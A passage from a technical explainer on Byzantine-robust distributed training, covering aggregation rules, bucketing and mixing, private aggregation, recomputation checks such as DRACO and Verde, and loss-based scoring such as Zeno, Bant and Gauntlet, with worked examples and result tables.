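Suppose a server has six workers, at most two of them bad. Two workers send gradients that pull a weight towards 0, and two send gradients that pull it equally hard towards 100. The last two have no data that bear on this weight, so they send a gradient of 0. The best value is 0 if the workers pulling towards 100 are bad, and 100 if the workers pulling towards 0 are bad. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any value it chooses is wrong by at least 50 in one of them. With a million in place of 100, the error would be at least 500,000.

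In either case, two of the four honest workers have a gradient and two don't, which gives B = 1. A third of the workers are bad, which is exactly the breakdown point for B = 1. For B = 2, the same argument uses 12 workers, of whom two pull each way and eight have no relevant data. An honest majority doesn't help if most of its members have no data relevant to the weight in question. A smaller B guarantees that more of them have such data. Allouah and colleagues use the same construction in their proof, except that the workers with no gradient here have a very small one there.

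Their experiment with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, is consistent with this. Training failed under all four robust rules once more than a quarter of the workers were bad. A breakdown point of a quarter would correspond to B² = 2. However, these rules don't reach the best possible κ, so they may have caused part of the failure.

Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, calculate G and B for regression problems instead of assuming values for them. In their model, B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of fresh examples each worker uses per round. Large enough batches therefore raise the limit back to one half, though true differences between the workers still leave an error. This doesn't contradict the six-worker example, because Toso and colleagues assume that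 all honest workers have inputs with the same spread in every direction, which rules out a worker with no information about a weight.

Ruan, Wang and Liu separate the error caused by differences in workers' data from the error caused by noisy batches. Without momentum, the remaining error is of order κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²), where σ² is the variance of the batch noise. Worker momentum removes the σ² term but leaves the G² term, and they prove both results are tight. Their tests with 17 honest workers on handwritten digits fit these results. When the workers had similar data but used one example per batch, momentum brought the robust rules close to plain averaging. When the workers had very different data and used 64 examples per batch, momentum made almost no difference and a gap remained.

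### Bucketing

Two methods make gradients more alike before a robust rule combines them. Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, has three steps:

1. The server puts the n gradients in random order.
2. It divides them into groups of s and averages each group.
3. It applies the median, Krum or another rule to the group averages.

Bucketing averages gradients in groups of s, which divides their variance by s if they are independent. But one bad gradient can corrupt its group's average, so the share of bad inputs can be up to s times as large. With four bad workers among 20 and s = 2, up to four of the ten groups are bad, which the median still tolerates. With s = 3, four of the seven groups could be bad, which is too many for the median. Krum can't use bucketing safely even with s = 2, because it needs 11 inputs to tolerate four bad ones and there are only ten groups.

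The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits in the 2020 experiments, with different data on each worker and s = 2.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
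| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Centred clipping did well even without bucketing because it limits how far each worker can pull the result but doesn't exclude anyone.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* replaces the random groups with groups of similar gradients. For each gradient, the server finds the n − f gradients closest to it, including itself, and averages them. It then applies a robust rule to the n averages.

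Suppose five honest workers send 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5, whose mean is 2.6, and two bad workers each send −50. The median of the seven values is 1. Mixing replaces each value with the mean of the five values nearest to it, counting itself. For each honest value, those five are the honest values, so all five become 2.6, while each −50 becomes −19.2. The median is now 2.6, the same as the honest mean.

Mixing doesn't help against every attack. If the two bad workers instead copy the honest worker that sends 0, the median is 1 without mixing and 0.8 with it.

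Mixing provably changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1). With one bad worker among 100, this bound is about 0.08(κ + 1), a large improvement for the median or Krum. With four among 20, it is 2(κ + 1), which is larger than κ, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement.

In the 2023 experiments, mixing helped more than the theorem guarantees. Four of the 17 workers were attackers, and each worker held mostly examples of a few of the ten digits. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Training without attackers reached 98.0% accuracy.

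| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing compares every pair of gradients, so it takes about as much computation as Krum. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) warns that both bucketing and mixing can lower a rule's breakdown point. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) treats mixing as the server simulating one round of averaging among neighbours, and uses this view to design a version with a tighter guarantee.

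### Hospitals that cannot share records

This problem is hardest for a group of hospitals that trains a model together. The hospitals can't pool or shuffle their records, and a specialist clinic's data really are different, so G stays large. Their main advantage is that they know each other, which may let them plan for fewer bad participants. If 20 hospitals need to tolerate only one instead of four, the factor on G² falls from 1/3 to 1/18. If they choose a larger f to be safe, the rule may ignore the few hospitals that treat a rare disease.

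Protecting privacy makes the problem harder. Touat and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct training examples from gradients. Secure aggregation guards against this by showing the server only the sum of all updates, but the server then can't compare individual updates, which Krum, the median and mixing all require. Differential privacy adds random noise so that the output reveals little about any one participant. If each hospital adds noise to its own update, honest updates move further apart. With κ = 1/3 and an average squared distance of 9, a rule's squared error is at most 3. Noise that adds 27 to the average squared distance raises this bound to 12.

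Protecting privacy adds error even when nobody attacks. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that the error is then at least of order d·G²·log(1/δ)/(ε²n²), where d is the number of weights, n is the number of participants, and smaller values of ε and δ mean stricter privacy. With twenty hospitals, n² is only 400, while d is often in the millions.

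*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) applies nearest-neighbour mixing to gradients hidden by secret sharing. To hide the number 5, a hospital can draw a random number, say 3, and send 5 + 3x to the hospital with label x. Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 receive 8, 11 and 14. A single share reveals nothing about the 5, but any two determine the line and therefore the 5. Each hospital can subtract its shares of two gradients and square the difference. The results lie on a parabola whose value at x = 0 is the squared distance between the gradients.

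The server receives these distances and the final result, but no individual gradient. The distances still reveal which hospitals have unusual data. With 20 hospitals, four of them bad, the method protects privacy against up to five hospitals that pool their information, provided none colludes with the server. Each hospital's traffic grows with d·n², which here is 400 times the number of weights. Egger and Bitar reduce this traffic by having hospitals estimate gradients from changes in the loss, which requires sending far fewer numbers. They tested this approach by fine-tuning language models.

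### What Giskard offers

Giskard, a system by Touat and colleagues, finds an approximate median by counting hidden values. It adds noise to each count instead of to each participant's update, so the noise doesn't push honest updates apart. Touat and colleagues simulated this without the cryptography on a set of handwritten characters, with 11,850 participants, 24% of them bad. Under the attack from *Fall of Empires*, with a loose privacy setting of ε = 100, Giskard's method reached 63.1% accuracy, compared with 16.0% for the better of two methods that add noise to each update.

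Because Giskard computes a median, it fails when participants' data differ greatly. In a test without privacy noise, 25 of 100 participants were malicious, and for nearly half, at least three quarters of their images showed the same digit. Accuracy under the same attack was 18%, compared with 96% when the data were more evenly mixed. CAF, a rule that repeatedly finds the directions in which gradients vary most and adjusts the gradients' weights, reached 97% on the uneven data, but Touat and colleagues consider it too resource-intensive to run on hidden inputs.

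Giskard also generates a lot of network traffic. Touat and colleagues calculated the traffic for finding the median of a single number in ten rounds of counting, with 10% of participants bad. The busiest participant would send and receive 392 GB in a group of 1,000 and 1.99 TB in a group of a million. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of weights, so even for a network with 100,000 weights, the busiest participant in a group of 1,000 would handle about 39 petabytes per update. Giskard's advantage over simpler designs also depends on having many participants. With 100, all the designs took about as long, so 20 hospitals would gain little from it.

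### Weighting workers by what they report

A hospital with 10,000 patients should arguably count for more than one with 100. FedAvg, the standard method in federated learning, weights each participant by the size of its dataset, but the server usually has to take that number on trust. If 19 hospitals have 1,000 records each and a twentieth claims a million, the twentieth gets 98% of the weight. A robust rule that uses these weights works only if the bad participants' share of the total weight stays below its limit, however many of them there are. Capping the weights helps limit that share. If no hospital can count for more than twice as much as another, four bad hospitals among 20 can hold at most a third of the weight.

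Reports about the type of data carry a similar risk. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) has each worker reweight its examples so that all workers train on the same mix of classes. If 10% of a hospital's scans show a tumour and the target is 50%, each tumour scan counts five times as much. Honest workers' gradients then become more alike as their datasets grow, provided that scans of the same class look alike at every hospital. But the paper shows that attackers can distort the target by reporting only the rarest class. If a disease makes up 2% of the honest hospitals' average and four of 20 hospitals report only that disease, its share of the overall average rises to 21.6%.

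In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) learn the weights during training instead of relying on reported sizes. The server sends out a trial update, and the participants return their losses and gradients on it. The server then shifts weight towards participants whose gradients reduce the overall loss. It caps each participant's weight and limits how many can have any weight. This takes two rounds of communication per step, and bad participants can still misreport their losses.

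### Training on public text

Pretraining on a public corpus avoids most of these difficulties because the operator has all the data and can assign texts to workers at random. Every honest worker's gradient then has the same expected value for the same weights, so G and B are zero apart from sampling differences. Larger batches and momentum reduce the remaining noise. If the operator instead gave each worker a different language or website, the workers would disagree as much as hospitals do. Karimireddy and colleagues name volunteer computing as a typical case in which a server with the whole dataset can overcome differences in data.

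Rare text still needs large batches. Suppose a word appears in one text in 1,000. A random batch of 100 texts contains it only 10% of the time, so the median gradient across workers for the word's input weights is almost always zero. If each worker takes 30 local steps of 100 texts before sending a pseudo-gradient, 95% of workers will have trained on the word.

Even with random assignment, fast GPUs take more local steps than slow ones in rounds of fixed length, so the operator should correct for the number of steps before it applies a robust rule. The operator knows how many texts it assigned to each worker, so a worker can't claim a larger share than it received. The operator still has to check whether the worker processed those texts, which is possible because it knows exactly which ones it assigned.

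## Checking gradients by computing them again

A gradient depends only on the weights, the texts and the settings of the calculation. If the operator records these, another machine can compute the gradient again and compare the results. This check doesn't rely on what other workers send, so it can detect a small coordinated shift that the median or Krum would accept. It also doesn't penalise an honest worker for unusual texts. However, it can't detect poisoned texts, and it takes as much computation as the original gradient.

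### Repeating everything

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) has several workers compute every gradient. In the simpler of its two schemes, which tolerates up to f bad workers, the server divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1 and gives everyone in a group the same data. It accepts the gradient that the majority of each group sends and adds up the results. Even if all f bad workers are in one group, the f + 1 honest ones outvote them. The sum is exactly what it would have been without an attack, so attacks that shift gradients slightly or hide backdoors in them fail too.

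Chen and colleagues proved that no scheme can guarantee the exact sum with fewer than 2f + 1 copies. With only 2f, the f bad workers could contradict the f honest ones, and the server couldn't determine which half was right. Gradient coding needs only s + 1 copies against s stragglers because the server can detect which results are missing.

Tolerating one bad worker therefore takes three times the computation, so a pool of 100 workers does the useful work of 33. Tolerating five takes eleven times the computation, and the same pool does the work of nine. If a tenth of all workers may be bad, adding machines hardly helps. Each gradient needs 21 copies with 100 workers and 201 copies with 1,000, so either pool does the work of about five.

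The DRACO experiments used 45 servers without GPUs, five of them bad, to train the image classifier ResNet-152. The table gives the seconds per step.

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and combining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2 | 28 | 0 | 30 |
| DRACO, majority vote | 21 | 39 | 8 | 68 |
| Geometric median | 2 | 40 | 212 | 254 |

The time spent computing gradients rose almost thirteenfold, but the whole step took only 2.3 times as long, because most of the original step was spent on communication. In a run that keeps its processors busy, the slowdown would be closer to elevenfold. The geometric median was slow mainly because of how the server computed it.

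### Checking a random sample

It is much cheaper to repeat only some of the gradients. Suppose a checker recomputes each submission with probability p, and a worker cheats k times. The worker escapes detection each time with probability 1 − p, and every time with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching the worker at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the checker recomputes each submission with probability p = 5%, it has only a 5% chance of catching a worker who cheats once. The chance rises to 51% after 14 bad submissions and to about 95% (1 − 0.95^60) after 60. On average, the checker catches a persistent cheat at the twentieth bad submission. The checks add 5% to the computation, however many workers are bad.

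Workers must not know in advance which submissions the checker will examine, so they publish a hash of each gradient, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the gradient changes, before the system draws the sample. The checkers must also be honest. If 30% of them cover for a cheating worker, the effective p falls from 5% to 3.5%, and the chance of detection after 60 bad submissions falls to 88%. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design that uses trusted hardware as the checker, meaning a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The hardware recomputes gradients at hidden, infrequent intervals and stops training if a difference is too large.

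*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) applied the same arithmetic to one scientist's finished training run. If a fifth of the run is fabricated and the checker repeats ten random segments, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Measurements on networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights roughly matched the formula. The paper also tested detectors that used statistics such as the size of each gradient, but none of them could distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that replayed genuine statistics.

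Checking is harder when workers send pseudo-gradients. To check the result of 30 local steps, the checker has to repeat all 30. It also needs AdamW's running averages from the start of the round. If the worker supplies them, it should have published their hash at the end of the previous round. Otherwise, it could invent values that suit its result.

### Deposits and bans

Suppose a paid worker receives R for each gradient and spends c on computing it. If a check exposes a fake, the worker loses the payment and a deposit D. An honest submission earns R − c, while a fake that costs nothing to produce earns (1 − p)R − pD on average. Honesty pays better if

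p(R + D) > c.

If the cost is $1, the payment is $1.20 and p = 5%, the payment and deposit together must exceed $20, so the deposit must exceed $18.80. A ban can have the same effect by taking away future profits. The worker makes 20 cents of profit per submission, so a ban alone deters cheating only if the worker expects to make more than 94 further submissions. A ban does not deter workers near the end of a run, or anyone who can easily return under a new name.

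A saboteur may gain far more than the price of a gradient. If ruining the model is worth $1 million to an attacker and one submission can do it, the deposit would have to exceed $19 million at p = 5% to deter the attack. Even then, an attacker willing to lose the deposit would have a 95% chance of escaping the check.

If a check catches a bad update late, the operator has to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the work, because every later update builds on the bad one. *Game of Coding* (2026) notes that systems that accept results unless someone disputes them often allow several days for a dispute. At Pluralis-8B's pace, three days is about 5,200 steps. A run therefore also needs a way to limit the effect of each submission before anyone has checked it.

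### Clipping combined with random checks

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, use centred clipping to limit the damage in each step and random checks to limit how many steps an attacker survives. Their method needs no trusted server. It assumes that fewer than half the workers are bad and that everyone has access to all the training data. Each step works as follows:

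1. A public random seed determines each worker's batch, so anyone can find out which examples the worker should have used.
2. Each worker computes its gradient, splits it into n parts and publishes a hash of each part.
3. Worker 1 collects the first part from everyone, worker 2 the second, and so on. Each combines the versions of its part by centred clipping and sends the result to all the others.
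4. The workers test whether each part was combined correctly.
5. They jointly draw random numbers to choose one or more validators and the workers to check. Each validator recomputes one worker's gradient instead of computing a new one of its own.
6. If a validator reports a mismatch, all the workers repeat the disputed calculation. They ban the accused if the gradient was wrong and the accuser if it was right.

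Besides the gradient parts, the workers exchange short messages whose volume grows with n². These matter little when the model is large and the group is small.

The test in step 4 relies on the fact that when the server repeats centred clipping until the result stops changing, the clipped differences from that result add up to zero. In the earlier example, with five honest workers, two bad ones sending −50 and a clipping radius of 0.3, the result settles at 0.92. The honest workers' differences then add up to 0.60, and the bad workers' clipped differences add up to −0.60.

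Publishing all the differences would take too much traffic for a part with millions of entries, so the workers draw a random direction and each publishes a single number, the inner product of its clipped difference with that direction. These numbers must also add up to zero. The worker that combined the part has to publish a hash of its result before the draw, so it can't choose an error that the test would miss. Accomplices can publish false numbers to hide the error, but an honest validator that recomputes their gradients will detect this.

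To draw the random numbers, each worker publishes the hash of a secret random string and then reveals the string. The combination of all the strings is unpredictable as long as one of them is. The others ban anyone who refuses to reveal their string.

Sometimes only the victim can see an offence, such as another worker failing to send it a part. The victim can then remove the offender, but must also leave the run. Attackers gain nothing by misusing this rule. If seven of 16 workers are attackers and one of them removes an honest worker, both leave, and the attackers' share falls slightly, to six of 14.

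With one validator among 16 workers, seven of them malicious, an honest validator checks a given attacker with probability 1/16 × 9/15, or 3.75% per step. If all seven attack at every step, it takes 37 steps on average to ban them all.

### Experiments with almost half the workers bad

Gorbunov and colleagues first trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers. Seven behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. The others usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With strong clipping and one validator, accuracy recovered from every attack except the one from *A Little Is Enough*, which required two validators. Ordinary all-reduce and the robust rules without checks failed under most of the attacks. With no attackers, the method's final accuracy was 0.6% lower than ordinary all-reduce's when clipping was strong and 0.1% higher when it was weak.

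The second test trained ALBERT-large, a compact language model, on 16 machines, again with seven attackers and one validator. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered much faster than it could have been trained to the same loss from scratch. Without attackers, the loss was at most 1.3% higher than with ordinary all-reduce. A larger test used 64 machines, including 31 attackers, and four validators. The honest machines banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to normal after about 150. Gorbunov and colleagues ran this test only once for each of two attacks. They left the attacks from *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires* out of the language-model tests, so the evidence that the defense works against small coordinated shifts comes from the image classifier.

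Clipping took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, under 3% of a 28.6-second step. Validation adds more overhead. One validator among 16 workers takes up 6% of their computation, and two take up 12.5%. This is still far less than DRACO, which would need 15 times the computation to tolerate seven attackers.

### A test for newcomers

Because a banned attacker may return under another name, Gorbunov and colleagues propose a trial period for newcomers. A newcomer computes gradients on its assigned batches and publishes their hashes, but the others leave its gradients out of the update. It becomes a full member only after passing T random checks. It must then keep contributing, and a single missing or wrong gradient leads to a ban. At most half as many newcomers as full members can be on trial at once, and the rest wait.

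This makes it pointless to divide one GPU between two identities. If the GPU computes honestly for each identity half the time, each passes ten checks with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If it supports only one identity, that identity is certain to become a member. The number of identities an attacker can maintain is therefore roughly proportional to its computing power. Copying another identity's gradient doesn't help, because each identity has its own batch, so the copy fails the check.

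With 64 workers and four honest validators per step, ten checks take about 160 steps. T should be large enough for the model to recover from one attack before the attacker can return for another. A patient attacker can still repeat the cycle indefinitely. Attackers assigned to validate each other can skip the checks and use the saved time to run a few extra identities, so the defense requires that they hold somewhat less than half of all computing power. Gorbunov and colleagues call the test a heuristic, and their convergence proofs don't cover it.

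### Why honest GPUs disagree

In a mixed pool of GPUs, honest results often have different hashes, because different GPUs can add numbers in different orders, which affects the rounding. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in FP16. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which FP16 can't represent, so it rounds back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

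A GPU's hardware fixes such choices. Badash and colleagues found that the matrix units in Nvidia's Ampere generation add eight products to the running total, then the next eight. The later Hopper generation adds all 16 at once and keeps one more bit of precision. In one of their examples, the product of the same two short lists of numbers is 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. DRACO's majority vote has the same problem as the hashes, since honest workers with different GPUs would count as disagreeing.

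The usual response is to accept small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines hashes with a numerical tolerance. The hashes show that nobody has altered the recorded data, and the tolerance allows for rounding when the client repeats the calculation. But attackers can hide small changes within the tolerance. If honest results differ by up to 0.001 and the checker allows 0.002, a worker can add 0.001 to an entry in every round without failing a check. These additions total 10 after 10,000 rounds, though each is usually far smaller than the shifts that robust rules allow.

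*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an attacker can do while staying within the checker's tolerance. Honest training was repeated on ten GPUs to measure how far the gradients normally differ. The checker compares the whole distribution of differences, because a single total can hide a large change in a few weights. In the tests, it detected every case of skipped data, stale updates, reduced precision and altered data. An attacker who knew the limit and stayed within it couldn't produce the targeted behaviour in these tests. The system wrongly rejected honest work at most 1.1% of the time under the setting changes tested, and it added 14.3% to the computation. However, the tests involved one provider fine-tuning a model for a client, and the paper excludes attacks on the optimiser's stored averages.

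### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that a trainer save checkpoints and a record of the data used between them, so that a verifier can repeat some segments of the training and accept results that are close enough to the saved checkpoints. It aimed to make faking the record take at least as much computation as training.

Later work showed that faking a record can take less computation. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) constructs false records by altering the training data. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presents fakes that work under many verification settings and need a fraction of the computation of earlier ones. It concludes that nobody can build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better theory of how deep networks learn.

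These objections apply less to a shared run in which the operator fixes the data and starting weights for every step. A worker in such a run can't choose data that make a false result look right, but it can still exploit a loose tolerance. In experiments by Su and colleagues, an attack on proof-of-learning succeeded even when the verifier had a checkpoint for every step.

### Making results identical

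Exact comparison becomes possible again if the checker can reproduce another GPU's rounding. Badash and colleagues wrote a simulator that does this on an ordinary processor, and its results matched the hardware's in all 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. The checker only needs to know which type of GPU did the work. The simulator is slow and covers only matrix multiplication, so it can't yet repeat a complete training step.

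*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead makes all GPUs add in the same order. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, and Verde's software library, RepOps, adds the terms of each sum in a fixed sequence while still letting the GPU compute many entries at once. The table shows how much longer this takes than Nvidia's usual routines.

| Model and task | T4, 16 GB | A100, 40 GB | A100, 80 GB |
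|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights, training | 258% | 312% | – |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, training | 374% | 67% | – |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, fine-tuning | – | – | 126% |

Small models slow down more because they have too little parallel work to keep the GPU busy. These figures compare calculations at 32-bit precision. Large models normally train mostly at 16 bits, which is much faster on recent GPUs, so the slowdown relative to normal practice would be greater.

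If honest trainers always get identical results, two of them can do the same job and a much weaker machine, the referee, can settle any dispute. Suppose they disagree after 8,000 steps. Each sends the referee hashes of checkpoints taken every 400 steps. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes diverge, and the trainers repeat it, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. They then repeat the first diverging 20 steps, saving after every step to find the first one where they differ. Each trainer repeats 420 steps in total, about 5% of the run.

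Once the referee knows the step, the trainers send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in it. The referee finds the first operation with matching inputs but different outputs, and computes only that one to learn who was wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Verde accepts the correct result if at least one trainer is honest, so tolerating f bad trainers takes f + 1 copies, compared with DRACO's 2f + 1. On a 40 GB A100, training the 1-billion-weight Llama twice with RepOps takes 2 × 1.67, or about 3.3, times the computation of one ordinary run. Cryptographic proofs, which need no second trainer, take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself. But if all the trainers collude, Verde accepts their false result.

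*TAO* (2025) uses a similar search for the disputed operation but allows results to differ within a numerical tolerance, which leaves some room to cheat. RepOps guarantees identical results only when each trainer uses a single GPU. Arun and colleagues leave training across many GPUs to future work, because it would also require fixing the order in which an all-reduce adds the gradients.

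## Scoring each submission by its effect on the loss

Checking a worker by repeating its calculation takes a lot of compute, and results from different types of GPU are hard to compare. A validator can avoid both problems by applying each submitted update to a copy of the model and measuring the loss on trusted data. It then keeps the updates that lower the loss, regardless of how the workers computed them.

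Suppose a model has a single weight w = 1, the loss is ½w² and the learning rate is 0.1. Two honest workers send gradients of 0.9 and 1.1, and five bad workers all send −1. The median is −1, which would move the weight away from the minimum. The validator instead tries each update separately, starting from a loss of 0.5.

| Update | New weight | New loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.414 | 0.086 |
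| 1.1 | 0.89 | 0.396 | 0.104 |
| −1 (sent five times) | 1.10 | 0.605 | −0.105 |

The two helpful updates average to 1.0, the true gradient. The median and Krum need an honest majority because they use only the workers' messages. A validator also uses trusted data, which the workers can't change, so it can reject harmful updates from any number of them. This method requires an honest validator and data that resemble the training data. An operator that trains on public text already has such data, but a group of hospitals may not.

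### Zeno and FLTrust

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, gave each update u at weights x the score

f_r(x) − f_r(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²,

where f_r is the loss on a small random sample, γ is the learning rate and ρ sets a penalty for long updates. The server discards the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. It doesn't need an honest majority, but b must be at least the number of bad workers, so at least one worker must be honest.

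Suppose 12 of 20 workers are bad and the server keeps the eight updates with the highest scores. Since eight workers are honest, each bad update the server keeps replaces an honest one that scored no higher on the sample. The server draws the sample after the updates arrive, so attackers can't tailor their updates to it.

Molodtsov and colleagues found an error in Zeno's convergence proof. The proof uses the same sample to choose the updates and to estimate the loss afterwards, but some updates are chosen only because they happen to suit that sample. Suppose 12 updates leave the true loss unchanged, and independent errors in measuring the change have a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the best-scoring of the 12 appears to lower the loss by 0.016. The error undermines the theoretical argument that a single example is enough for the test, although one example did work in the Zeno experiments.

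Those experiments trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers. When 12 workers sent gradients with the wrong sign, training diverged under the plain average, the median and Krum. Under Zeno it converged, but more slowly than training without faults. At each step, Zeno tested the current model and 20 candidates on four images. This took 84 evaluations, less work than one worker did on its batch of 100 images.

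*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) scores each update by its direction instead of by its effect on the loss. The server computes its own update, g_0, on a clean dataset of about 100 examples. Each worker's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and g_0, or zero if the similarity is negative. The server rescales every update to the length of g_0 and averages them, using the trust scores as weights.

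For example, suppose g_0 is (1, 0) and three workers send (3, 4), (0.8, −0.6) and (−50, 0). Their trust scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The first update shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), the second already has length 1, and the third has zero weight. The weighted average is (0.71, 0).

In a test on handwritten digits, 60% of the participants colluded and knew the server's update. The final error was 4%, the same as with ordinary averaging and no attack. Cao and colleagues also proved a bound that holds for any number of attackers, but it requires a bowl-shaped loss. The bound grows with √(d/N), where d is the number of weights and N is the number of clean examples. For 8 billion weights and 100 examples, that factor is about 8,900, so the bound is useless in practice for a large language model.

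### Bant

Bant, the method that Molodtsov and colleagues propose, returns to measuring the loss, on a fixed set of trusted data. It weights each worker by how much its update lowers that loss and also remembers earlier rounds:

ω_i(t) = (1 − β)·ω_i(t−1) + β·(worker i's fall in loss)/(the sum of all falls in loss).

Updates that raise the loss count as zero in this formula, and the server leaves them out of the current step. Suppose all seven workers in the example start with a weight of 1/7 and β is 0.5. The two honest workers get weights of 0.30 and 0.35. The five bad workers each keep 0.07 from their past weight, but the server doesn't use it in this step. The resulting update is 0.65, which points in the right direction but is shorter than the true gradient.

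Unlike Zeno, Bant doesn't need to know how many workers are bad. Unlike the learned weights of Parsa and colleagues, it doesn't rely on participants to report their own losses. The proof for the version described here assumes a convex loss. A variant called AutoBant, which chooses the weights by minimising the trusted loss directly, has a guarantee for non-convex losses. In both cases, some error remains if the workers' data differ or the trusted sample is small.

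Molodtsov and colleagues tested the methods on heart recordings from five hospitals, using 100 recordings from a separate public dataset as trusted data. The table shows how well the models detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The measure is the geometric mean of the share of cases found and the share of healthy recordings correctly identified.

| Attack and share of bad hospitals | FLTrust | Zeno | Bant |
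|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Wrong labels, 60% | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Random gradients, 60% | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| *Fall of Empires*, 80% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| *A Little Is Enough*, 40% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Bant was still useful when four of the five hospitals were bad, though the table makes it look slightly better than it was. Its F1 score, which also reflects how many alarms are false, fell from 0.83 without an attack to 0.68 in that test. FLTrust's failure is harder to explain, since Cao and colleagues had reported success with 60% attackers. It may have failed because the trusted recordings came from outside the five hospitals, and FLTrust works only if its clean data are similar enough to the training data.

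### Gauntlet's loss score

Lidin and colleagues applied loss scoring to strangers who train a language model for money. Their mechanism, Gauntlet, ran on Bittensor, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together) that pays participants in its own tokens. Bittensor is divided into projects called subnets. In each round, the participants, or peers, upload pseudo-gradients, and a validator tests a random few of them. Peer p's score is

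LossScore_p = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ_p, D),

where θ is the current model, Δ_p is the peer's pseudo-gradient, D is a random batch of training text and β is the size of the trial step.

The trial step is shorter than the real one because a single pseudo-gradient is noisier than the average of many. The benefit of a step grows in proportion to its length, but the harm from noise grows with the square of its length. If a full step lowers the loss by 0.010 through its useful part and raises it by 0.015 through noise, the score is −0.005. A step half as long scores 0.005 − 0.00375, or about +0.001.

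Scores also vary widely from round to round, even for a peer that always works in the same way, so scores from different rounds are hard to compare. Within a round, however, Lidin and colleagues found that the order of the scores matched the quality of the work fairly well. Gauntlet therefore uses only the order. It treats each round as a match between the tested peers and updates each peer's rating, called its LossRating, with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in multiplayer games.

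### Detecting copies and outdated models

To discourage peers from copying one another's uploads, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own texts in every round. The validator computes the LossScore once on those texts and once on random ones. Training on a text usually lowers the loss on that text more than on others, so an honest peer should do better on its assigned texts. The validator keeps a running average of the outcomes:

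μ_p ← γ·μ_p + (1 − γ)·s,

where s is +1 if the score is higher on the assigned texts and −1 if it is higher on the random ones. If an honest peer passes 80% of these tests, its μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier passes about half of them, because the peer it copied trained on different texts, so its μ stays near zero. With γ = 0.9, chance alone would still move a copier's μ up and down with a standard deviation of 0.23.

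This test shows that a submission contains some training on the assigned texts, but it doesn't rule out other content. A peer could copy another's pseudo-gradient, train briefly on its own assigned texts and submit the sum. Lidin and colleagues don't test this strategy.

In each round, the validator gives a larger group of peers a faster check that doesn't require running the model. A peer fails if its upload is missing, outside the time window or in the wrong format. It also has to send two values from each of its model's weight tensors. The validator averages the differences between these values and its own, then divides by the learning rate to get a score. In the first Gauntlet run, each update moved every weight up or down by exactly the learning rate, so the score is a rough estimate of how many updates the peer has missed. With a learning rate of 0.001, an average difference of 0.004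 gives a score of 4, above the limit of 3. The estimate is rough because a weight that moves up and then down again shows no difference. The peer also chooses which numbers to report, so the check is better at detecting accidental errors than deliberate false reports.

Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75. Ignoring any loss tests in between, five failures in a row reduce μ to 24% of its earlier value, and ten reduce it to 6%.

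### Rewards and selection

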